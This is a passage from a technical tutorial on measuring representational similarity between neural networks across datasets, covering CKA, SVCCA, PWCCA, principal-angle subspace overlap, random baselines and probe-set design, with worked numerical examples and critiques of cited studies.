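Magill and colleagues checked their SVCCA results with transfer learning. They copied the first few layers of a network trained on one problem into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on another problem. If the frozen layers are general, the new network should do as well as the old one. SVCCA and transfer learning showed the same trends in generality as the width varied, which is good evidence that the SVCCA scores reflected something about how the layers could be used.

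Kornblith and colleagues varied the training images as well as the labels. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes. They then compared corresponding layers on both test sets, so each network processed images from its own dataset and from the other. They also scored pairs of networks trained on the same dataset, and pairs in which one network was untrained.

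Using linear CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar to networks trained on CIFAR-100 in their early layers but not in their later ones. Similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower, so the early layers must have become alike through training. The same experimental design works just as well for SVCCA or PWCCA.

### How much does shared training data matter?

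These three studies compared a few fixed kinds of training data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap gradually. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-100 that shared anywhere from none to all of their training images, and measured linear CKA between the two networks. On CIFAR-100 test images, the fitted line rises from a CKA of 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with identical training sets. Sharing training images made the networks more similar, but even those trained on the same images were far from identical. Most of the remaining dissimilarity presumably came from the randomness of training.

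In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only the labels. They built a dataset of coloured shapes and digits, which a network can learn to classify by shape, digit, colour or any combination of these. The fitted CKA was about 0.01 when one network learned shapes and the other learned digits. It was 0.33 when each network learned two attributes, one of them in common, and 0.65 when both learned all three.

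The task appears to have a very strong effect, but the number of classes also changed, from 8 and 10 in the first case to 800 for each network in the last. A network that must tell 800 combinations apart has to retain more about each picture, which could raise the similarity by itself. Comparing two networks with 800 unrelated classes each would show how much of the increase comes from the overlap.

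The effect of missing data can also be very local. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, study machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. They trained ten reference networks from scratch without one of the classes, then compared them with the original network, which was trained on every class, and with another network trained without that class. The table shows each network's average linear CKA with the ten reference networks, measured in the layer before the output.

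| Network compared with the references | Images of the missing class | Images of the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all classes | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Trained without the class | 0.800 | 0.926 |

Leaving a class out of the training data made almost no difference to the similarity on images of the other classes, but lowered it from 0.800 to 0.580 on images of the missing class. A single score over all the images would have hidden this.

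The two columns are harder to compare with each other. Networks trained without the class were less similar to each other on that class (0.800) than on the others (0.926), perhaps because none of them had learned stable features for it. The gap could also arise because the second column covers several classes, and the large differences between classes can raise CKA.

### The probe set decides which directions count

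A low score on a shared probe set has at least two possible explanations. The networks may have learned different features, or one of them may have no well-defined features for these inputs. For example, a satellite-image classifier might have a direction in neuron space that separates runways from roads. On photographs of cats, the activations may hardly vary along that direction, and any remaining variation may be unrelated to runways.

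Comparing two satellite classifiers, trained from different seeds, on the same cat photographs gives a baseline. If they score as low with each other as with the animal classifier, the low score is not evidence that the difference in training data mattered.

The probe set also affects the score when both networks have well-defined features for every input, because it determines which directions SVCCA keeps and how much weight PWCCA gives to each.

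Suppose two networks each have a layer of two neurons. Neuron 1 responds identically to an animal's size in both networks. Neuron 2 responds to a vehicle's colour in one network and to its number of wheels in the other. All pairs of neurons except the two size neurons are uncorrelated. On animal photographs, neuron 1 has a variance of 199 and neuron 2 has a variance of 1. On vehicle photographs, the variances are reversed.

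| Measure | Animal photographs | Vehicle photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.00 |

SVCCA keeps only the shared direction on the animals, because neuron 1 accounts for 99.5% of the variance there, and only the unrelated directions on the vehicles. The networks are the same in both columns, and each score correctly describes how they respond to that set of images.

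Plain CCA gives the same result for both sets only because the example holds the correlations fixed. In a real network, the correlations can also change with the inputs. For example, two neurons might both respond to an object's outline in line drawings but to different textures in photographs.

### Similar inputs can make unrelated networks look alike

Two networks can also get a high score because of similarities among the inputs. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network will give them similar activations, even if its weights are random.

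A random linear layer shows why. Let x and x′ be two inputs, and let W hold the weights of p neurons, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance σ². The inner product of the layer's responses to x and x′ is, on average,

pσ² xᵀx′

Any wide random layer therefore approximately reproduces the table of similarities between the raw inputs, up to a constant factor, so linear CKA between two such layers is close to 1.

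CCA has a stronger form of the same problem. If each layer has at least as many neurons as the input has dimensions, both layers' neurons span the same subspace of example space as the input features, such as pixels. Every nonzero canonical correlation is then 1, however many images the probe set contains. Nonlinear functions and further layers weaken this effect but may not remove it.

Comparing scores with the shuffled baseline doesn't reveal the problem, because shuffling removes the agreement that comes from the inputs along with any that comes from learning. Two random networks can therefore score far above the baseline.

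Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of two ResNet image classifiers after adding large random changes to all their weights. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the layers had a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained ResNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have been much more similar.

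Their remedy is to subtract the part of each network's similarity table that the inputs can explain. Let K₀ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs and K_X the table for a layer. The adjusted table is

K_X − αK₀, with α = ⟨K₀, K_X⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. This α is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, which makes the remainder as small as possible. For CKA, a further step removes negative eigenvalues, so that the result is again a valid table of inner products. After the adjustment, the random networks scored 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair 0.72.

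Twenty images are very few, but Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test. They compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks, the adjustment raised the proportion from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, all the trained pairs scored significantly higher with adjusted CKA, and none did with ordinary CKA. In the deeper blocks, none did with any method, perhaps because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

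The adjustment assumes that the inputs have an additive effect on the table of similarities. It may also remove real agreement, since both networks might have learned to preserve some similarities between inputs because those similarities are useful. It applies only to measures built on tables of similarities, and Cui and colleagues did not test it on CCA.

A comparable correction for CCA would subtract from each neuron's activations their best linear prediction from the pixels, then correlate what remains. This would remove the exact agreement between random linear layers, but not whatever random nonlinear layers have in common, so untrained networks would still be needed as a control.

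### Symmetric inputs can make equivalent networks look different

The inputs can also make scores misleadingly low. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider a layer whose inputs are directions on a circle. Its four neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or not at all if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by an angle φ gives another layer that is equally good for any task that treats all directions alike. A suitable linear readout can recover the input perfectly from either layer.

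The similarities between inputs nevertheless depend on φ. For four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the inner product of the responses to neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. Linear CKA between the layers with these two values of φ is about 0.82, even though the layers are equivalent.

CCA doesn't solve the problem, although it appears to when there are only four inputs. With four inputs, one centred layer spans all three available dimensions and the other spans two of them, so both canonical correlations must be 1. With many inputs spread evenly around the circle, the four canonical correlations are 1, 1, 0.89 and 0, with a mean of 0.72. The first two correspond to the coordinates of the input, which both layers represent exactly. The other two correspond to by-products of the neurons' nonlinear responses.

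Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to encode images, and noted that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that structure irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA and make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different, and reports similar results for linear CKA.

### What untrained networks have in common

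Recent studies that include untrained networks mostly find that these networks have little in common with trained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down the similarity table of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. Untrained networks scored near the minimum, as did raw pixels and random noise. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that, on two measures, alignment was 30 to 100 times higher for trained models than for randomly initialised ones.

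These results are compatible with the score of 0.99 that Cui and colleagues found between two random networks. That comparison used the first layer, where both networks still largely reproduce the similarities between the inputs. Mahner and colleagues looked at the layer before the output and mainly compared untrained networks with trained ones. By that depth, the trained networks have moved away from the similarities between raw pixels. A study with only one type of untrained control could therefore miss the problem.

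The result can also depend on small technical choices. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network matched activity in the human primary visual cortex better than a trained one. The paper now carries a note that this result is not robust, and *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces the result to a normalisation convention.

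### Does the ranking survive a change of probe set?

Even if similarity scores depend on the probe set, their ranking might not, so a pair of networks that is more similar than another pair on one dataset might also be more similar on the next. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, using 64 vision models and 23 datasets that included everyday photographs, textures and medical images. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset, and then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets.

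The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of pairs mostly carries over, but the scores on one dataset account for only about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. The correlation is also unaffected by a change in the overall level, and would still be 1 if every score on the second dataset were half as high as on the first. The result therefore supports statements like "A is more similar to B than to C", but not a particular value of the score.

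Similarity scores changed little across datasets for pairs of networks with very high or very low average similarity, and changed most for pairs in between. Scores agreed better between datasets of the same type than between datasets of different types. Scores on aircraft photographs and medical images agreed poorly with those on almost all other datasets.

How the models learned also affected how consistent their similarities were, more than architecture or model size did. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least consistent when supervised models, which learn to predict labels, were compared with each other or, especially, with models trained to match images with text.

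Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features may not transfer to datasets without those categories. They also note that the layers they used in the self-supervised models may be further from the models' task. The effects of training objective and training data were also hard to separate, because only the image-text models had the largest training sets.

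These results all come from CKA, with checks using RSA and a more local version of CKA. It's unclear whether rankings based on SVCCA or PWCCA would be as stable. SVCCA rankings might be less stable, because SVCCA discards a direction entirely when its variance falls below the threshold.

Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Wild Comparisons*. When they compared networks on inputs unlike the training data, and on narrow subsets such as a single class, the similarity scores changed, but the relative comparisons changed little for what they call "reasonable datasets". Mahner and colleagues also found that their ranking of models was largely preserved on a second set of images (rank correlation 0.81).

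The order can still reverse. In another experiment, Li, Vu and colleagues varied the proportion of classes shared by two CIFAR-100 networks. The table shows linear CKA at the two ends of the fitted lines.

| Probe set | No shared classes | All classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| MNIST digits | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| House numbers | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Networks with more classes in common were more similar on the unfamiliar digits and house numbers, as one would expect, but less similar on CIFAR-100 images. Li and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the larger spread of the features in networks with more shared classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because CKA ignores the overall scale of the activations. A study with only one of these probe sets could have reported either conclusion, depending on which set it used.

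### A design with both probe sets

The safest way to compare two networks trained on different datasets is to run both on both datasets and report a separate score for each dataset. Kornblith and colleagues used this design, with a few additions, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

1. Set aside inputs from A and B that neither network saw in training. The memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues show how misleading the training inputs can be. Take the same number from each dataset, and preferably at least five to ten times as many as the layer has neurons.
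2. Train several networks on A and several on B from different seeds, and keep some untrained networks of the same architecture.
3. Run every network on both probe sets, in the same order, and record the same layer.
4. On each probe set, score the pairs of interest (one network trained on A and one on B), same-data pairs (A with A, and B with B), and untrained pairs (two untrained networks, and an untrained network with a trained one).
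5. Compute the shuffled baseline for each probe set.

Combining the two probe sets and reporting one score can be very misleading. Suppose A contains animals and B contains satellite images. Almost any layer will separate them, so both networks share at least that one direction. Suppose it accounts for half the variance in each layer, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 directions that are unrelated between the networks. Linear CKA is then 0.25/(0.25 + 50 × 0.01²), or about 0.98. SVCCA keeps 50 directions, only one of which is shared, and gives 0.02 (both figures ignore chance correlations). Neither score measures how similarly the two networks represent the animals, or the satellite images.

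With separate scores, the controls show how to read each result.

| Score for A and B networks | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Close to the same-data pairs on both probe sets | The choice of training data had little effect on this layer |
| Close on one probe set, well below on the other | The networks differ mainly in how they represent the second set |
| Well below on both, but above the untrained pairs | Training produced some common structure, but the choice of data also mattered |
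| No higher than the untrained pairs | The similarity may come from the inputs or the architecture |

The two types of same-data pair can give different similarity values. If the A networks have similar representations of B's images but the B networks don't, or the reverse, there is no single ceiling, and reporting both values is better than averaging them.

The relative drop that Magill and colleagues used makes the results easier to compare across probe sets. In the unlearning study, the relative drop is (0.800 − 0.580)/0.800, or about 28%, for images of the missing class and about 1% for the other classes. But these percentages come from linear CKA, and another measure could give different ones.

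A third probe set, unfamiliar to both networks, can also help because neither has the advantage of familiar inputs. Mahner and colleagues chose their images partly because they don't appear in common training sets. But the networks may handle those images in ways that have little to do with what they learned, so this set should supplement the other two.

A researcher can't use this design when the networks can't process each other's inputs or when only the recorded activations are available. Separating the effect of the data from that of the networks then requires methods that don't need matched rows.

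Two datasets usually differ in several ways, such as their images, labels, number of classes and number of examples. Even with every control in place, the scores can show that the choice of dataset mattered, but not which difference was responsible. Finding that out requires training more networks on datasets that differ in only one respect, as Morcos and colleagues did by using identical images with different labels.

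## Comparing the subspaces that two datasets occupy in the same neurons

When a researcher runs one network on photographs and then on satellite images, the two activation matrices have different inputs as rows but the same neurons as columns. Each dataset makes the layer's activations vary more along some directions in neuron space than along others, and principal angles measure how closely the two sets of directions align. The same method works for a transformer's residual stream, with its coordinates in place of neurons. It can also be used, with more caution, to compare two fine-tuned copies of one model.

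### The procedure

Let X_A and X_B be the activation matrices for datasets A and B. Both have d columns, one per neuron, but they can have different numbers of rows.

1. Centre each matrix by subtracting its own column means.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each matrix and keep the top k right singular vectors as the columns of V_A and V_B. These are the k directions in neuron space with the most variance.
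3. Compute the singular values of V_AᵀV_B, which are the cosines of the principal angles.
4. Report the subspace overlap, which is the mean squared cosine:

(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²/k

SVCCA uses the same decomposition but keeps the left singular vectors, which have one entry per input. This comparison uses the right singular vectors, which have one entry per neuron, so computing V_AᵀV_B requires the same neurons but not the same inputs.

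*JIVEAdapter* (2026) uses this score to find the most similar task, and notes that it is 1 only when the subspaces are identical and 0 only when they are perpendicular. When the subspaces differ in size, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension, so a score of 1 means only that the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

For example, suppose that photographs make neurons 1 and 2 vary independently, and satellite images do the same to neurons 1 and 3. With k = 2, the cosines are 1 and 0, and the overlap is 0.5.

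Some studies report only the smallest principal angle. *Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability* (2016) does this for recordings from the same electrodes on different days, and *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) does it for two quantities that a vision network represents. This measure is lenient. In the example, the smallest angle is zero even though half of each subspace has no counterpart in the other.

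### The overlap of random subspaces

Unrelated subspaces still overlap a little. Take a random unit vector in neuron space and write it in terms of d perpendicular directions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each averages 1/d. The k directions in V_A therefore account for k/d of the vector's squared length on average. If V_B consists of k such vectors, ‖V_AᵀV_B‖² averages k × k/d, and the expected overlap is

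k/d

This random expectation corresponds to the shuffled CCA baseline, p₂/(n − 1), with neurons in place of inputs. If the subspaces have different dimensions, k is the larger of the two. The overlap of 0.5 in the example would be below the random expectation of 2/3 in a layer of three neurons, but 250 times the expectation in a layer of 1,000.

Random directions in a large layer are nearly perpendicular, so an angle can look large and still be much smaller than expected by chance. With k = 16 and d = 5,888, a random direction typically lies about 87 degrees from the subspace, so 78 degrees would be a clear sign of agreement. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) draws random directions, measures their angles to a fixed subspace, and calls an observed angle large only if it exceeds a low percentile of the random angles.

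In large models, almost any two subspaces computed from activations overlap more than the random expectation of k/d. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model whose residual stream has 5,120 coordinates. The model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf used the differences in activation to compute a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. These subspaces had a mean overlap of 0.513, 657 times the random expectation of 4/5,120. But subspaces built in the same way for writing style overlapped even more across the topics, at 0.801. The comparison with style is therefore a better guide to how special the reckless-careful subspaces are than the factor of 657.

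The k/d baseline is easy to exceed partly because a network's activations rarely fill neuron space. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, but its activations across all inputs are spread evenly over only 50 dimensions. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces within those 50 dimensions have an expected overlap of 10/50, or 0.2, whereas k/d is 10/1,000, or 0.01. An observed overlap of 0.1 would be ten times k/d but only half the overlap expected between two random subspaces of the layer's activity.

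### Weighting the directions by variance

In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used a baseline of this second kind and a different score. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals waited for a signal and then reached for a target. They compared the activity of the same neurons in two 300-millisecond windows, one during preparation and one during movement.

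Their alignment index measures how much of one dataset's variance falls within the other dataset's subspace. If C_A is the covariance matrix of dataset A, v₁ to vₖ are the columns of V_B, and λ₁ to λₖ are the variances along A's own top k directions, the index is

(v₁ᵀC_A v₁ + … + vₖᵀC_A vₖ)/(λ₁ + … + λₖ)

The denominator is the most variance that any k directions could capture, so the index runs from 0 to 1. Elsayed and colleagues used k = 10.

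The overlap counts all k directions equally, while the index gives more weight to the directions in which A varies most. In the earlier example, suppose photographs give neuron 1 a variance of 9 and neuron 2 a variance of 1, while satellite images give neuron 1 a variance of 1 and neuron 3 a variance of 9. The overlap is 0.5 whichever dataset is treated as A. The satellite subspace captures 9/10 of the photographs' variance, but the photograph subspace captures 1/10 of the satellite images' variance. The index is therefore asymmetric, like PWCCA.

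The index is also more stable than the overlap when two directions have nearly equal variance. If a slightly different sample of inputs swaps A's tenth direction for its eleventh, the overlap can change by a tenth, but the captured variance hardly changes.

In both monkeys the index was close to zero. To test whether chance could explain this, Elsayed and colleagues drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the neurons over the whole task. The real index was lower than those of the random subspaces, so preparation and movement seem to share fewer directions than expected by chance. A comparison with k/d could hardly have shown this in a large network, because if k/d is 0.01, the index can be at most 0.01 lower.

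Four existing models of motor cortex did not reproduce such a low index, but the later network model in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* did.

Perpendicular subspaces can still hold related activity. Elsayed and colleagues found that a linear map from the preparatory activity predicted the movement activity well. Fitting this map required matched rows, because the preparatory activity for a leftward reach had to be paired with the movement activity for the same reach. The index didn't use that pairing, so it couldn't have revealed the link.

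Comparing different movements in the same brain area gives a very different result. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) compared the 12-dimensional subspaces of each pair of tasks, using recordings of about 66 neural units per session from monkeys performing several wrist and grasping tasks. The three smallest angles averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees, below the significance thresholds of 31, 39 and 45 degrees obtained from artificial data that kept the covariance over time and targets but not across neurons. One task's subspace captured 83% as much of a second task's variance as the second task's own subspace did, which is essentially an alignment index of 0.83.

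*Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* compares subspaces by counting dimensions rather than measuring angles. It compares the number of dimensions needed to describe the activity in each task with the number needed for all the tasks together. If every task uses the same subspace, pooling the data adds no dimensions, and if the subspaces are perpendicular, their dimensions add up. By this test, the subspaces changed substantially between tasks in the premotor cortex but not in the primary motor or somatosensory cortex.

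### Relabelling the neurons

None of these scores require matched inputs, but they all require matched neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and on some dataset neurons 1 and 2 vary while neurons 3 and 4 stay constant. Swapping neuron 1 with 3 and neuron 2 with 4, and reordering the weights to match, gives a copy of the network that computes the same function.

When both networks run on the same inputs, their activation matrices contain the same columns in a different order. The columns therefore span the same plane in example space, and both canonical correlations are 1. In neuron space, the original's activations vary along axes 1 and 2 and the copy's along axes 3 and 4, so with k = 2, V_AᵀV_B contains only zeros and the overlap is 0.

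| Change to one activation matrix | CCA on matched inputs | Subspace overlap in neuron space |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows | Score can change | No effect |
| Reorder the columns | No effect | Score can change |
| Use a different number of inputs | Impossible | Allowed |
| Use a layer of a different width | Allowed | Impossible |

Reordering the rows has no effect on the overlap because the right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which stays the same.

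The overlap is undefined for two separately trained networks of different widths. If the widths are equal, it can be computed, but the result depends on the arbitrary order of each network's neurons. Training is equally likely to produce any order, so the relevant figure is the average overlap across all orderings. This average is close to k/d if the entries of each direction sum to about zero.

The average can be much higher if both layers have a direction in which all the neurons rise and fall together. Relabelling can't change that direction, so if both subspaces contain it, the overlap is at least 1/k. With k = 4, that is 0.25, even if the networks have nothing else in common.

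A researcher could first align the two networks by fitting a map from one neuron space to the other. For example, they could run both networks on a shared calibration set, giving matrices X and Y, and find the rotation Q that makes YQ as close as possible to X. The second network's subspace V_B then becomes QᵀV_B, which they can compare with V_A. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this general approach for language models with different architectures. It calls the neuron indices "incommensurate" and uses CCA on matched examples to align the models' subspaces.

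Alignment requires matched inputs again, but only for the calibration set. Those inputs must also make both layers vary along the directions that A and B occupy, because the map is undetermined along any direction they miss. Fewer than d independent calibration inputs will always miss some directions. If both networks can process a calibration set, they can probably process A and B too, and it is then simpler to compare the networks on both datasets directly. Alignment is mainly useful when recordings of A and B already exist and nobody can rerun the networks.

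Two fine-tuned copies of one model are an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues treat the neurons as the same across a model's training checkpoints and use the overlap to track changes between them. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, moves the subspaces associated with behaviours such as sycophancy, while reward-based training mostly preserves them.

If copy 1 processes dataset A and copy 2 processes dataset B, a low overlap could come from the data or from the fine-tuning. Running both copies on both datasets lets the researcher separate these two effects. It also provides matched inputs, so the researcher can check whether neuron 17 in one copy still correlates with neuron 17 in the other. If most neurons don't correlate with their counterparts, the overlap between the two copies is no longer meaningful.

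### Task subspaces inside a Llama model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses principal angles to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. It compares this task with similar questions about weekdays and hours, and with ordinary addition. The questions about months aren't paired with the questions about weekdays, but every question passes through the same residual stream.

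For each task, they searched for a subspace of up to 16 dimensions that controls the answer, rather than choosing directions by variance. A subspace controls the answer if copying the activations within it from one prompt into another changes the output as predicted. They then averaged the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks' subspaces. The answer subspaces became more similar around layers 16 to 20, where their similarity was well above that of 1,000 pairs of random subspaces.

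The average of unsquared cosines has a higher baseline than the overlap, which averages squared cosines. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096 coordinates, the unsquared average is about 0.05 and the overlap is about 0.004, so the two scores are not comparable. Random subspaces are also a fairly weak control here, because Feucht and colleagues started each search within the directions that explained at least 90% of the variance. If the tasks share those directions, the searches started closer together than random subspaces would be.

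Their stronger evidence comes from interventions. They copied activations from a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, using only the directions in the two tasks' subspaces, and the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. Around layer 18, this worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. This shows that the model can use the information in these directions in the same way for different tasks, whereas high overlap shows only that the tasks use similar directions.

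Overlap alone predicts such effects poorly. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) removed the subspace for one kind of refusal from several language models and measured the change in other kinds. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap affected each other strongly. The effects were also often one-sided, which a symmetric score cannot express.

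### Eight image domains and two very different scores

In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, Radwan (2026) makes the much broader claim that the top 16 directions of variation in modern vision encoders (networks that turn images into lists of features) form the same geometric object, whatever the images show. To test this across image domains, Radwan put the features of five encoders side by side, so that each image gave one row of 5,888 numbers, and found the top 16 directions separately for each domain from 1,000 images. The eight domains were natural photographs, CT scans, satellite images, microscopy, sketches, depth maps, thermal images and pictures of galaxies.

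The median overlap between domains was 0.042. The random expectation is 16/5,888, or 0.0027, so the subspaces agree about 15 times as much as random ones, but they are still nearly perpendicular. The main score in the paper, Procrustes-CKA, had a median of 0.604 for the same pairs of domains. Its definition is

PCKA(A, B) = ½[CKA(X_A V_A, X_A V_B) + CKA(X_B V_A, X_B V_B)]

X_A V_A is a table with one row per image in A and 16 columns, which hold the image's positions along A's directions. X_A V_B holds the same images' positions along B's directions. Each CKA therefore compares two tables with matched rows. The images in A don't have to correspond to those in B, because every image has positions along both sets of directions. This is possible only because both domains have the same features.

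The overlap measures whether the two datasets' directions coincide, while Procrustes-CKA measures whether those directions arrange the same images in the same way. Perpendicular or nearly perpendicular directions can produce the same arrangement if the features are redundant. Suppose 25 neurons respond identically to every CT scan, but only the first of them responds to sketches. The main direction for CT scans is an equal mixture of all 25 neurons, and the main direction for sketches is neuron 1 alone. With k = 1, the overlap is the squared cosine between these directions, which is 1/25, or 0.04. But the positions of the CT scans along the two directions are perfectly correlated, as are those of the sketches, so Procrustes-CKA is 1. Putting five encoders side by side makes this kind of redundancy likely.

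Radwan describes the result as a shared rank with a private basis, and says the structure is the same up to a rotation. Any 16-dimensional subspace can be rotated into any other, so a match up to rotation is not a finding by itself. Rotation also does not explain the gap between the scores, because rotating the axes within either subspace changes neither score. Each domain's images keep much of their arrangement when viewed along another domain's directions, and this is the informative result.

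Even random directions preserve some of it. For 16 random directions per domain, Procrustes-CKA had a median of 0.19 across the first four domains, where the real directions scored 0.679. The size of this baseline is predictable. If D is the effective number of dimensions of the activations, CKA between two random k-dimensional slices of them is roughly

k/(k + D + 1)

Radwan reports effective dimensions between 60 and 300, which would give values from 0.21 down to 0.05 for k = 16. The observed 0.19 is near the top of this range, and the values for the real directions are far above it.

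Two other controls support the result across domains. Directions derived from raw pixels scored only 0.263 on the four domains, and the median stayed between 0.647 and 0.701 when any one of the five encoders was left out. But a random slice is a weak baseline, because principal components favour high-variance directions by design. Random subspaces drawn from the covariance of the features, as in Elsayed and colleagues' study, would be a harder test. Untrained encoders would show how much of the agreement comes from the images themselves.

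None of these controls compares one encoder with another, because all eight domains went through the same five networks. The claim that different encoders converge depends on a separate experiment, which used ordinary CKA on 13,394 matched photographs. Twelve encoders trained by classification, by contrasting images or by matching images to text had a mean calibrated CKA of 0.865. Two encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images scored 0.116 with each other, but this figure comes from a single pair. The first group's score was 7.4 times the second's on photographs, but 1.22 times on the other domains.

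The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's main one. Many encoders arrange natural photographs similarly, and in one fixed set of five encoders, the leading directions for one kind of image preserve much of the arrangement of another kind. The directions are mostly different, though. Radwan also found that the features aren't interchangeable between encoders. After a classifier trained on one encoder's 16 scores was rotated to fit another encoder, it kept a median of only 57% of the usual accuracy.

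### Choosing k

If k is greater than d/2, the two subspaces must share at least 2k − d dimensions, and if k equals d, the overlap is 1 for any two datasets. Subspaces also have to overlap in CCA when there are too few inputs.

*Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) probably illustrates this. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance for each of four kinds of image in one model. Even the largest principal angles are below 0.001, which the paper interprets as evidence of strongly shared features. Subspaces from real data would hardly ever agree this closely in every direction unless at least one of them filled almost the entire space. Reporting the number of directions kept, alongside d, would show whether that happened here.

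A small k can also mislead, because the cutoff may fall between two directions of almost equal variance. The best check is to repeat the comparison over a range of k, with a new baseline for each. Gallego and colleagues (2018) got the same result for every dimension from 8 to 15. Radwan's four-domain score rose steadily from 0.55 at k = 4 to 0.79 at k = 64. But by the rough formula above, with an effective dimension of 60, the score for random slices would rise from 0.06 to 0.51, so the margin over chance would be smaller at k = 64.

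*Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1* chooses k by testing how well different numbers of components reconstruct held-out data. The estimates ranged from three to five, and the study used four. When comparing stages of training, it makes sense to keep k fixed, as *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* does for each architecture, because otherwise a change in the score may reflect only a change in k.

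### Means and dominant directions

Without centring, the first direction can mostly reflect average activity, as with the uncentred P-vectors. Two unrelated datasets can then share it almost exactly. With k = 4, this shared direction alone gives an overlap of nearly 0.25.

Subtracting one common mean from both datasets can make their subspaces look more similar as their individual means get further apart. Each matrix keeps an offset along the line that joins the two means, and if the offset is large, that line appears among the top directions of both. Centring each dataset separately avoids this but discards the difference between the means, so it helps to report the distance between them as well.

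A single strong direction can dominate the result even after centring. Sharma and colleagues found high overlap between the subspaces for different kinds of refusal, largely because all of them included directions tied to the model's general choice between refusing and complying. After they removed the two directions most closely tied to that choice, the overlaps ranged from low to high. They compared subspaces of k = 2 dimensions, so one shared direction is enough for an overlap of at least 0.5.

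The scale of each neuron's activations also matters, because a neuron with very large activations can determine the first direction for every dataset. Elsayed and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each neuron's activity by its range plus a constant. Any such scaling should use the same factor for a neuron in both datasets, since different factors would change the angles between the subspaces.

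### How many inputs are enough?

The two datasets don't need matched inputs, but each needs enough inputs to estimate its directions. With too few, the estimates are noisy and the measured overlap is too low, whereas CCA scores would be too high.

Suppose the activations of a layer with 5,000 neurons have a variance of 11 along one direction and 1 along every direction orthogonal to it. With 1,000 inputs, a standard result from random-matrix theory gives a squared cosine of about 0.63 between the estimated main direction and the true one. Two separate samples of 1,000 inputs from the same dataset would then have an overlap of about 0.40 at k = 1. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the overlap would be about 0.90. Radwan's overlap of 0.042 comes from 1,000 images per domain and 5,888 features, so sampling noise may account for some of the apparent difference between domains.

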